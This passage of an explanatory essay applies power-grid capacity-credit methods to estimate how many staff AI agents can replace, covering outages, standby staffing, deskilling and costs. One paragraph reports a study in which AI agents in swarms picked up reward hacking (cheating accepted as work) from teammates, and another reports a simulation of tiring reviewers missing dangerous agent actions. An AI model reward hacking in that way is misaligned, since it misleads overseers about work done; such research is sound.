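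Planners also use a simpler target, the reserve margin, which is the installed capacity beyond peak demand as a percentage of that peak. For 2029/30 PJM needs a margin of 20.4%, or 120.4 megawatts of plants for every 100 megawatts of forecast peak. The margin is easy to check, but two grids with the same margin can have very different chances of a shortage if the plants in one of them tend to fail on the same day.

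### The calculation

The standard measure of capacity credit is effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which dates from a 1966 paper by the engineer L. L. Garver. EPRI's *Resource Accreditation Methods* gives the steps:

1. Calculate the grid's LOLE without the new source. In EPRI's example, it is 0.1 days a year at a demand of 10,000 megawatts.
2. Add the source and calculate the LOLE again. It will be lower.
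3. Raise demand, usually by the same amount in every hour, until the LOLE is back at 0.1. In the example, this takes 570 megawatts, which is the source's ELCC.

A source's credit is its ELCC divided by its rated capacity, expressed as a percentage. If 100 megawatts of solar panels let the grid carry another 50 megawatts of demand, their credit is 50%.

Instead of raising demand, a planner can remove dependable plants until the LOLE returns to its old level. EPRI describes a similar method, equivalent firm capacity, in which the planner removes the source and finds how much perfectly dependable capacity would make up for it. Either way, the planner finds the answer by trial and error. Energy Exemplar's *Automation Applications in the Energy Industry* (2026) describes a common version of this search, which repeatedly halves the range containing the answer and typically needs 5 to 15 simulations.

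A planner can also use a shortcut and multiply a plant's capacity by the share of time it is available, so a plant that is broken down 5% of the time gets credit for 95% of its capacity. EPRI considers this reasonable for conventional plants on a large grid if their breakdowns have no common cause.

That condition often fails. Dison (2022), in *Resource Accreditation Considering Correlated Outages*, started with a gas plant that the shortcut credits at 95% and subtracted the effects of plants failing together. Accounting for days when unusually many plants are out, which averages don't show, lowers the winter credit by 2.7 percentage points. Cold weather, which freezes pipes and valves at many plants at once, lowers it by another 10 points, and interrupted gas supplies lower it by 6.2, leaving a final winter credit of 76%. Dison also estimated a loss of 2.3 points from shared equipment, such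 as a transformer that serves several units, but the 76% does not include it.

These are all common-mode failures, in which many units fail together for the same reason. On average, the plants in Dison's example are at least as available in mild weather as the shortcut assumes, but their failures come in clusters, which a grid has to be able to survive.

### How credits fall as a technology spreads

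PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* rates nuclear plants at 96%, combined-cycle gas plants at 75%, onshore wind at 37% and solar panels that follow the sun at 7%. Lazard's firming calculation used 12% for solar, which is already out of date. PJM has also projected the ratings to 2042/43, but those figures are only indicative. The table uses PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*.

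| Plant type | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2031/32 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% | 83% | 74% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 41% | 18% |
| Solar, tracking | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Storage, 4 hours | 59% | 57% | 34% | 19% |

PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* explains that its model replays past weather, including a cold spell in January 2014. Wind farms did well on 7 January and less well on 8 January. As the grid gains wind farms, a repeat of 7 January becomes less of a threat, and more of the remaining risk comes from days like 8 January, when wind output is low across the whole region. Another wind farm does little to help on such a day, even though the turbines themselves do not get worse after 2031/32.

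Growth explains less of the decline in storage's value. PJM attributes this decline mainly to winter shortages that last longer than a four-hour battery can run. But storage also becomes a larger part of the grid, and batteries cannot recharge one another during a long cold spell. Solar's value can't fall much further because most of the risk is already in winter.

PJM's ratings are marginal, meaning that they measure what one more megawatt of each type would add:

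credit = reduction in unserved energy from a little more of this type ÷ reduction from the same amount of perfect capacity

Unserved energy is the demand the grid fails to meet, so this version counts the size of shortages as well as their number. A marginal credit suits a decision about building the next plant, but it understates what the existing plants contribute together, because the first wind farms helped more than the last ones did. This probably explains why the 120.4 megawatts of plants that PJM wants for each 100 megawatts of peak demand count as only 92.3 megawatts of dependable capacity, which is less than the peak.

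### A staffing example

Applied to an insurer's agents, at a fixed standard of service, the same idea gives:

credit = (staff needed without agents − staff needed with agents) ÷ capacity of the agents

All three quantities must use the same unit, such as the number of claims an examiner settles in an hour. The formula adapts the power-grid method, and the example below is original and uses invented numbers.

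Demand is 80 units in 98% of hours and 100 units in the other 2%. The insurer allows a shortage in at most 1% of hours. Staff are fully dependable. Agents are available 95% of the time, at moments unrelated to demand, and they visibly stop when they fail. (Undetected errors are a separate problem, which a count of working agents cannot reveal.)

Without agents, the insurer needs 100 units of staff. With only 80, it would be short-staffed in every busy hour, which is 2% of the time and twice the limit.

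Suppose the insurer adds 20 units of agents that all fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same online service. With 80 units of staff, a shortage occurs only when the agents stop during a busy hour, which happens in 5% × 2% = 0.1% of hours. The insurer can therefore withdraw 20 units of staff, so the agents' credit is 20 ÷ 20 = 100%.

With 40 or even 100 units of such agents, the insurer can still withdraw only 20 units of staff. If it kept fewer than 80, every stoppage would cause a shortage, even at ordinary times, and stoppages take up 5% of hours.

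| Agents, all failing together | Staff needed | Hours with a shortage | Staff withdrawn | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 80 | 0.1% | 20 | 100% |
| 40 units | 80 | 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
| 100 units | 80 | 0.1% | 20 | 20% |

The 100 units of agents could do 95% of all the work, because they can meet peak demand whenever they are running, but they would replace only a fifth of the staff.

The result changes if the agents come in blocks of 10 units that fail independently. The chance that exactly j of n blocks are down is then:

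C(n, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j blocks out of n. With two blocks and 80 units of staff, the insurer needs both blocks in a busy hour. At least one is down 9.75% of the time, so the insurer falls short in 2% × 9.75%, or about 0.2%, of hours.

With four blocks and 60 units of staff, a busy hour needs all four blocks, so there is a shortage whenever at least one is down, which happens 18.5% of the time. An ordinary hour needs two, so there is a shortage only when three or more are down, which happens 0.05% of the time. Shortages therefore occur in 2% × 18.5% + 98% × 0.05% = 0.42% of hours.

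Even with ten blocks, the insurer still needs some staff. Without any, a busy hour would need all ten blocks, and at least one is down 40.1% of the time. An ordinary hour would need eight, and three or more are down 1.15% of the time. The total chance of a shortfall is 2% × 40.1% + 98% × 1.15% = 1.93%, which is too high. With 10 units of staff, the insurer can lose one block in a busy hour and three in an ordinary one without a shortfall, and the total chance falls to 2% × 8.6% + 98% × 0.10% = 0.27%.

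| Agents, in independent blocks of 10 | Staff needed | Hours with a shortage | Staff withdrawn | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 80 | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| 40 units | 60 | 0.42% | 40 | 100% |
| 100 units | 10 | 0.27% | 90 | 90% |

The availability shortcut would give 95% in all six cases. That figure is slightly too low for small groups, because the insurer can tolerate some shortages and a small group's failures rarely matter outside busy hours. It is far too high for a large group whose agents fail together.

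A reserve margin would also mislead the insurer. Ten units of staff and 100 units of agents together exceed the peak by 10%, which is enough if the blocks fail independently. If they all fail together, the insurer is short in 5% of hours, with 10 units of staff to handle at least 80 units of work.

These credits are averages over the whole group, unlike PJM's. When agents fail together, the first 20 units have a marginal credit of 100% and any further units have none. An insurer that already has 40 units would therefore replace no more staff by adding another 20, though it might expect to replace 10 more units of staff because its average credit is 50%.

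### What else the credit depends on

An insurer can raise the credit by using two suppliers. Suppose each provides 50 units of agents that all fail together, but independently of the other supplier's. With both suppliers, the insurer needs only 30 units of staff, because the staff and one supplier's agents can together handle an ordinary hour. Shortages occur when both suppliers are down (0.25% of hours) or when exactly one is down during a busy period (9.5% × 2% = 0.19%), for a total of 0.44% of hours. Together the suppliers replace 70 units of staff, though each alone would replace only 20. EPRI calls this a diversity effect, and a common example on power grids is solar panels paired with batteries.

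A small overlap in the suppliers' downtime erases this gain. If both are down together in more than 1% of hours, a fifth of each one's downtime, the insurer needs 80 units of staff again and the credit falls back to 20%.

The timing of failures matters as much as their number. If the agents' 5% of downtime included every busy hour, the insurer would need all 100 units of staff, and the agents would have a credit of zero no matter how many there were. Solar panels are in roughly the same position on a grid whose shortages come on winter nights. An insurer could face this problem if its agents handled floods well and fires badly. After a wildfire, demand would peak with claims that every copy of the agent fails to settle.

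The service standard alone can also determine how many workers the agents can replace. Unlike demand for power, many claims can wait. Suppose the insurer has 100 units of agents and no staff, and the agents stop for two hours when demand is at its ordinary level of 80 units an hour. They return to a backlog of 160 units and clear it in eight hours with their spare capacity of 20 units an hour. If they take claims in order of arrival, no claim waits much longer than two hours. A firm that promises a decision within a day could therefore rely on agents far more than one that has to answer the phone, as long as outages stay short.

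### Do agents fail together?

Real services are down much less often than the agents in the example. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks outages through users' reports, recorded 22 incidents in twelve months, totaling 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime, or 0.26% of the year. If the example's agents all failed together in 0.26% of hours, the insurer could meet its 1% limit with no staff, and 100 units of agents would have a credit of 100%.

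That conclusion depends on how the insurer sets its limit. With a limit of 0.1% of hours, the credit would be 20%. It would also be 20% for a firm that works 40 hours a week if all 22.5 hours of downtime fell in working time, because they would make up 1.1% of the firm's hours. A limit on the number of hours also doesn't reflect how bad each hour is. An insurer without staff would settle no claims during an outage, whereas the insurer in the example with 80 units of staff would still get four-fifths of the work done in the worst hour.

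Agents from one supplier should probably count as a single block. McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*, reported that an outage of Anthropic's Claude models on 13 November 2026 hit the website, the programming interface that firms use, the coding tool and the connectors to other software. A hundred agents running on that interface would all have been affected at once. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in large AI services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Most of these are faults in systems that many customers share.

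Using several suppliers helps less if they go down at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described as unusual. If three services were each down 0.26% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about half a second a year.

The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected "compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, none of the three largest cloud providers had reported downtime, and all three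 AI companies had fixed their services within two to three hours. Many users kept partial access, and a firm cannot estimate how often suppliers fail together from one event. The outages are still a good reason not to multiply the suppliers' failure rates and rely on the tiny probability of joint failure that results.

Agents from different suppliers can also depend on the same service the firm uses. Before the November outage, a problem at Microsoft caused most requests through Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 to fail. If an insurer keeps its claims files in one online service, agents from two AI companies will both stop working when that service goes down.

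Agents can also fail together because their models share weaknesses, even while every service is up. The studies of AI reviewers showed that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and the errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. If the example's ten blocks of agents stopped with the same correlation, the credit would be about 40% instead of 90% under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for clustered failures. This is only an illustration, because Kohli measured wrong judgments about sentences, not agents stopping work. It suggests that failures can reduce the credit a lot even when they are far from perfectly synchronised.

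Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

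For an insurer, this kind of failure is worse than an outage because a cheating agent seems to be working, so the insurer counts capacity it doesn't have. When somebody notices, the insurer may have to stop every agent that was in contact with the cheat, which would turn the hidden failure into a common-mode outage. Vaid's experiments show that agents that share messages should not count as independent blocks merely because they run separately. The experiments do not show how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary office work, so they cannot supply a failure rate for the calculation.

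No firm has a long enough record of agent failures to establish how many workers a group of agents can replace. PJM bases its ratings of power plants on weather since 1993 and plant performance since 2012. But suppliers replace AI models every few months, so a firm would have to estimate rare shared failures from a short history of systems it no longer uses.

### Fewer readings in a Swedish trial

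Few studies have measured how much staff work AI saves at an equal standard. One of the best is a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which compared radiologists supported by AI with the usual two radiologists without it. The AI analysed images and was not an agent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

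Interim results had shown a 44% lower reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. If each scan normally gets two readings, that leaves an average of 1.12, so the AI seems to have replaced the second reader for most scans. Because quality held up, this is much better evidence of saved work than a count of automated tasks, which can rise while the work gets worse.

A 44% reduction in reading workload does not mean that a clinic could manage with 44% fewer radiologists, because it does not measure the staff needed at the worst moment. The figure counts readings, not hours, and the remaining readings may take longer if they are the difficult ones. Radiologists also have duties besides reading scans, which the AI does not reduce. Most importantly, the figure is an average over a period when the AI was in use, while a capacity credit depends on what happens when the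 AI is not in use.

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 scans a week and normally needs ten radiologists to read each scan twice. With AI it needs 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, or 5.6 radiologists. If the AI stops for a day and the clinic returns to double reading, it falls 176 readings behind, which the staff can make up with some overtime. If outages are this short, the clinic could cut its staff by close to 44%. But if a faulty update takes the AI out of use for four weeks, the staff can double-read only 560 of each week's 1,000 scans, and 1,760 scans would be unread by the end. If the staff read scans in order of arrival, the oldest of these would have waited about 12 days. A clinic that promises results within a week would need at least 7.5 radiologists to do so throughout such an outage, which reduces the saving from 44% to 25%.

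## Keeping people ready to take over

A clinic that needs 7.5 radiologists to get through a long AI outage has to pay them even in the months when the AI works. The cost depends on what the spare people are for. Some redo the tasks that an agent fails each day, while others stand by for an outage or a surge in demand. Both groups have to maintain their skills, which may fade if an agent does nearly all the work.

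Power grids keep reserves that respond at different speeds. On a typical American grid, some plants adjust their output every few seconds to match demand. Others hold back power they can deliver within about ten minutes if a large plant fails, and a third group stays switched off but can start within half an hour. The slower reserves are usually cheaper, since a plant that is switched off burns no fuel. An insurer that uses AI agents to handle claims can similarly keep some people ready to take over sooner than others.

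| What people are for | Nearest equivalent on a grid | How soon the insurer needs them | Cost while nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing failed tasks | Plants that adjust all the time | Minutes | Some slack in each working day |
| Standing by for an outage or surge | Plants held back or ready to start | Minutes to days, depending on what the insurer promises customers | Full wages, unless people have other work they can drop |
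| Keeping the skill to do either | Test runs of a plant that rarely operates | Not urgent, but slow to rebuild | Time spent on claims the agent could have handled |

Keeping people on standby costs much less if they can do other useful work while they wait. In a hypothetical example, an insurer that pays ten idle examiners $50 an hour each spends $1 million over a 2,000-hour working year. If the examiners spend that time auditing old claims, which can wait when they are needed elsewhere, and each hour of auditing is worth $40 to the insurer, the net cost of standby falls to $200,000.

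### Why average workload misleads

Suppose an agent handles 240 claims an hour and passes 10% of them to a reviewer, who can clear 30 an hour. The reviewer is busy only 80% of the time, so the staffing looks generous. But claims arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a claim's arrival to its completion is:

time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

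Here μ is the number of claims the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. If μ is 30 and λ is 24, the answer is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes, including two minutes for the review itself.

| Claims arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per claim | Wages per claim at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | $3.33 |
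| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | $2.08 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | $1.85 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | $1.72 |

Going from 24 claims an hour to 29 saves 36 cents a claim and makes each claim take six times as long.

It also leaves little spare capacity to clear a backlog. If 60 claims an hour arrive for two hours, they leave a backlog of 60. A reviewer who normally receives 24 an hour can clear it in about 10 hours, but one who normally receives 29 needs about 60 hours. A small change in the agent can also cause long delays. If it passes on 12% of its claims instead of 10%, the average time rises from 10 minutes to 50, and at 12.5% the queue grows without limit.

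The formula assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waiting time would halve, but it would still climb steeply as the reviewer approached full load. Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. When two reviewers share a single queue of 48 claims an hour, each claim takes 5.6 minutes on average, including the wait, instead of 10, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has claims waiting. Sharing helps much less when every source of work surges at once.

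### Reviewers who tire

The queue formula treats the reviewer as equally careful all day. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The simulation used 125 risk-scored actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. The reviewer saw every action that scored above a threshold, and the rest went ahead unchecked.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

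| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. But capacity mattered more than the review rate. Choosing the best rate reduced the danger let through by 13 to 17 percentage points, while raising capacity from 10 reviews to 50 reduced it by 34 points at the best rate.

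Turan points out that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no people took part. The simulated reviewer never rests, and Turan had labelled about two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. A firm therefore shouldn't copy the 64%. But the simulation exposes a gap in review policies like the one in the clinical audits, which was based on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time however many cases they receive. If reviewers tire, each extra case also makes the other reviews worse.

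*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends slipping known bad results into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, which would let a firm replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with one based on its own data.

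### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, keeps remote workers on standby. Its cars drive themselves but can ask these workers for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 cars.

The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so remote staffing came to about 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $1.50 per ride. The actual cost of remote staffing is probably lower because about half of the workers are in the Philippines, but the estimate excludes mechanics, roadside crews and other support staff. The staffing ratio may also have changed. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October, and no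 newer staffing figure seems to be public.

Waymo gave more detail in a letter to a US senator, published with one from the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026). The remote workers take requests from a shared pool, and Waymo plans staffing by city and time of day. Requests grow more slowly than miles driven, and the cars resolve most of them before a worker answers. Waymo did not disclose the number of requests, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the 70 workers have.

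On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told its California regulator in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

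Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as those caused by dark traffic lights.

This would have been hard to foresee from the average workload. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. If each of 7,000 crossings had taken a remote worker 30 seconds (an invented figure), the total would have been about 58 hours of work. Five or six people could have done that between noon and 11 p.m. if the requests had arrived evenly.

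Delays may also have created more work. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote help may struggle to untangle them if it treats each car separately. A slow answer on a crowded street can therefore lead to more requests for help, which does not happen in the simple queue.

The backlog also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

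According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Yet the dispatchers' calls, including time on hold, would have filled only about half of one person's time over those five hours. A few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered most of them promptly, unless many other callers were using it too. Sharing staff between tasks shortens ordinary waits but can leave an urgent call waiting behind hundreds of routine questions.

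Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in help requests and a way to notify its cars of local power outages so that they send fewer requests. Grid operators similarly pay factories to use less electricity during shortages. Reducing demand is probably much cheaper than paying a large standby team all year to cover a few evenings of high demand. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). A state law that took effect in July requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

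A firm can also make waiting safer. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe when nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. A firm whose agents can stop harmlessly needs fewer people on fast standby. This is easier for the insurer because a claim can be left until someone is free to handle it.

A fix for one cause of failure may not help with another. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

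### Rehiring after cuts

A firm can rehire after letting people go, but this is a very slow way to get backup staff. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision in August. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank had insisted the system reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but had to concede that calls were rising. Managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. In a statement carried by the Cootamundra Herald, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

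Even if the 2,000 figure was right, it doesn't seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls fill about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. To fill 45 jobs, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected larger reductions in calls later, but then it would have been cutting staff before the work was gone.

Commonwealth Bank noticed early enough to let the affected staff keep their jobs, but Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had to recruit. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Klarna began hiring human customer service staff again in 2025, and that its chief executive acknowledged the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are. News stories are a poor guide because firms that cut staff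 without trouble seldom make the news.

### Skills that fade

The staffing calculations so far have assumed that people are fully able to take over. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that an overseer needs to know the work well and follow what the agent is doing, and that long use of agents weakens both abilities. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from AI tools simpler than agents.

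One of the few direct measurements comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced AI with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

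The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so differences between the patients or a change in workload could explain part of the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study covered only 1,443 examinations, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 percentage points to over 10. The study cannot show whether the loss would grow over time or whether practice would reverse it. It also tested the skill of spotting things on a screen, which may fade differently from the skill of judging an insurance claim. Still, the doctors were experienced and the period was short, so a firm shouldn't assume that its experts will stay as good as they were.

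Practice is the obvious remedy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain the skills they need for oversight. In the earlier insurer example, a person took 22.5 minutes to settle an easy claim and 12 minutes to check one. If the insurer has 1,000 easy claims a week and has people settle 50 of them instead of checking them, this adds about nine hours of work a week, or roughly $440 at $50 an hour.

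But 50 claims divided among 20 examiners give each person only two or three a week. If each examiner needs ten a week to stay in practice, the insurer has to reserve 200 claims, a fifth of the total, at a cost of $1,750 a week. The practice each examiner gets therefore depends on the number of people on standby as well as the number of claims. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice is enough.

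### Who will check the work later

Practice keeps existing experts capable, but it doesn't replace them when they retire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will shrink the supply of new experts. People become experts by doing routine work for years, and agents are taking over the routine work that firms used to give to beginners. Fewer beginners now means fewer people who can check agents' work later, when there will be more of it. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop", and add that experts may speed up the decline by recording what they know, because firms can use those records to train the AI that replaces them.

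The effect would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 300 experts and training takes ten years. Each year ten experts retire and ten newly trained people replace them. If firms halve their intake of beginners today, the number of experts stays at 300 for a decade, then falls by five a year, to 250 after another ten years. Once firms notice a shortage, they need ten more years to train replacements.

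This delay also makes the argument hard to test, and there is little evidence so far. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, Bussewitz reports. This suggests that experienced checkers remain valuable, though Ford also credits AI with part of its recent quality gains. It isn't evidence of a shortage, because Ford was able to find the engineers. They presumably learned the work before the tools existed, and a company in the same position in 2040 might find fewer.

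IBM is tripling its graduate hiring, even though its AI agent for personnel questions answers 94% of queries (Illingworth (2026), *The Work AI Handed Back*). This is some evidence against the argument, because the supply of beginners may hold up if other firms do the same. But we can't infer much about a whole economy from one company's hiring plan, and the new graduates will become experts only if their jobs include work that teaches them to judge an agent's results.

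However, Catalini and colleagues also say that AI can generate realistic practice cases, which could help beginners reach mastery sooner. An insurer could give trainees a thousand old claims with known answers, including rare kinds of fraud that an examiner might otherwise see once in ten years. If this cut training from ten years to five, firms could respond to a shortage twice as fast. But someone would still have to hire the trainees, and each firm has a reason to leave that to others because it may lose the people it trains to a competitor.

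The need for human experts could also fall if AI reviewers improve enough. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can safely take over checking, because models share blind spots, and the tests of AI reviewers described earlier provide some support for this. But those tests cover only current models, and the profession in the example would not begin to shrink until the late 2030s.

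## Adding up the system cost of an agent

People who stand by for an outage can spend the rest of the day reviewing an agent's work. A firm that added up the costs of reviewers, standby staff and everything else separately would therefore count some wages twice, and might reject an agent that saves money.

Published models already combine some of these costs. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) adds together model charges, human oversight and infrastructure for a software project, but leaves its constants to be fitted to real projects. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates mixed teams of developers and agents. It adds up developers' pay, agent charges and losses from escaped bugs, then divides the total by the number of features delivered. Neither model has a term for staff kept on in case the agents stop.

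### The combined formula

The formula below, an original construction, adds that term. For each case that a firm has to complete:

system cost = a + m + w + s + x × L

w = e × v + d × h

s = k × h − w, or zero if that is negative

- a is what the agent charges for one attempt.
- m is monitoring and set-up, spread over all the cases.
- w is the wages for reviewing and redoing. Here e is the review rate, v the cost of one review, d the share of cases in which a reviewer finds a wrong result, and h the cost of having a person do the whole case.
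- s is the wages of extra standby staff. Here k is the share of normal volume that people must be able to handle when the agents stop.
- x is the share of cases with an escaped error, and L is the average loss from one, including any part that falls on customers.

The term s counts only the standby staff whom the firm would not already employ as reviewers. This is reasonable for an outage, because stopped agents produce nothing to review, so every reviewer is free to take over. It is too optimistic for a surge in demand, when the agents produce more drafts than usual and keep the reviewers busy.

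A firm can also easily double-count the cost of redoing failed tasks. The agent's price divided by its success rate already includes the cost of repeated attempts, so a firm that has people redo the failures should use the price of a single attempt. That price should be an average over many runs. El-Ramly cites evidence that the same model can process up to 30 times as much text on one run of a task as on another.

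### A $25 case

Suppose a person costs $25 per case and an agent costs $2, close to the prices that Wang and colleagues found for office tasks. The agent gets 75% of cases right. A review costs $6.75, or 27% of the cost of human work, matching the ratio of review time to working time in the GDPval study. Reviewers catch every wrong result, people redo it correctly, and monitoring costs nothing. The success rate and the last three assumptions are invented, and the assumption that reviewers catch every error is very unrealistic.

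If people review everything, the cost per case is:

$2 + $6.75 + 0.25 × $25 = $15.00

Now suppose the firm reviews only the 30% of cases that the agent flags as doubtful, and half of those are wrong. Reviewers then find errors in 15% of all cases, and the other 10% escape:

$2 + 0.3 × $6.75 + 0.15 × $25 = $7.78

The lighter policy saves $7.22 per case but leaves an error in one case in ten, so it is the better choice only if an escaped error costs less than about $72.

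Both figures assume that the firm can send home anyone it does not need that day. Suppose instead that it must be able to handle 80% of its normal volume when the agents are down. It then needs staff costing 0.8 × $25 = $20 per case, whatever those people do while the agents are working.

| Cost per case | Review everything | Review the flagged 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges | $2.00 | $2.00 |
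| Reviewing and redoing | $13.00 | $5.78 |
| Extra standby staff | $7.00 | $14.22 |
| Total before error losses | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| Cases with an escaped error | 0% | 10% |

Lighter review now saves no money because the people it frees are already on the payroll, and the firm gets 10% more errors. Herbold's simulation likewise assigns work to developers before agents, because the developers' salaries are due either way.

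The agent saves the firm $3, or 12%, over using a person. Comparing prices alone would have put the saving at 92%. Adding the full $20 of standby to the $15 would have given $35, making the agent seem $10 more expensive than a person.

That $3 also has to pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs $100,000 a year (another invented figure), the firm needs more than 33,000 cases a year to save anything.

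The result is weaker if standby staff have other useful work. Suppose their work in each spare hour is worth 80% of the wage, as in the earlier example of examiners who audit old claims. The net cost is then $16.40 with full review and $10.62 with light review, and light review is again worth considering if an error costs less than about $58. A firm should therefore find out what its staff would do with the spare time before it cuts back on checking.

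### What changes the total most

The next table keeps full review and changes one number at a time. It halves and doubles each of the first three inputs, which are the agent's failure rate, the cost of a review and the agent's price.

| Change | No standby requirement | Staff must cover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15.00 | $22.00 |
| Agent right 87.5% of the time | $11.88 | $22.00 |
| Agent right 50% of the time | $21.25 | $22.00 |
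| Review costs $3.38 | $11.63 | $22.00 |
| Review costs $13.50 | $21.75 | $22.00 |
| Agent costs $1 | $14.00 | $21.00 |
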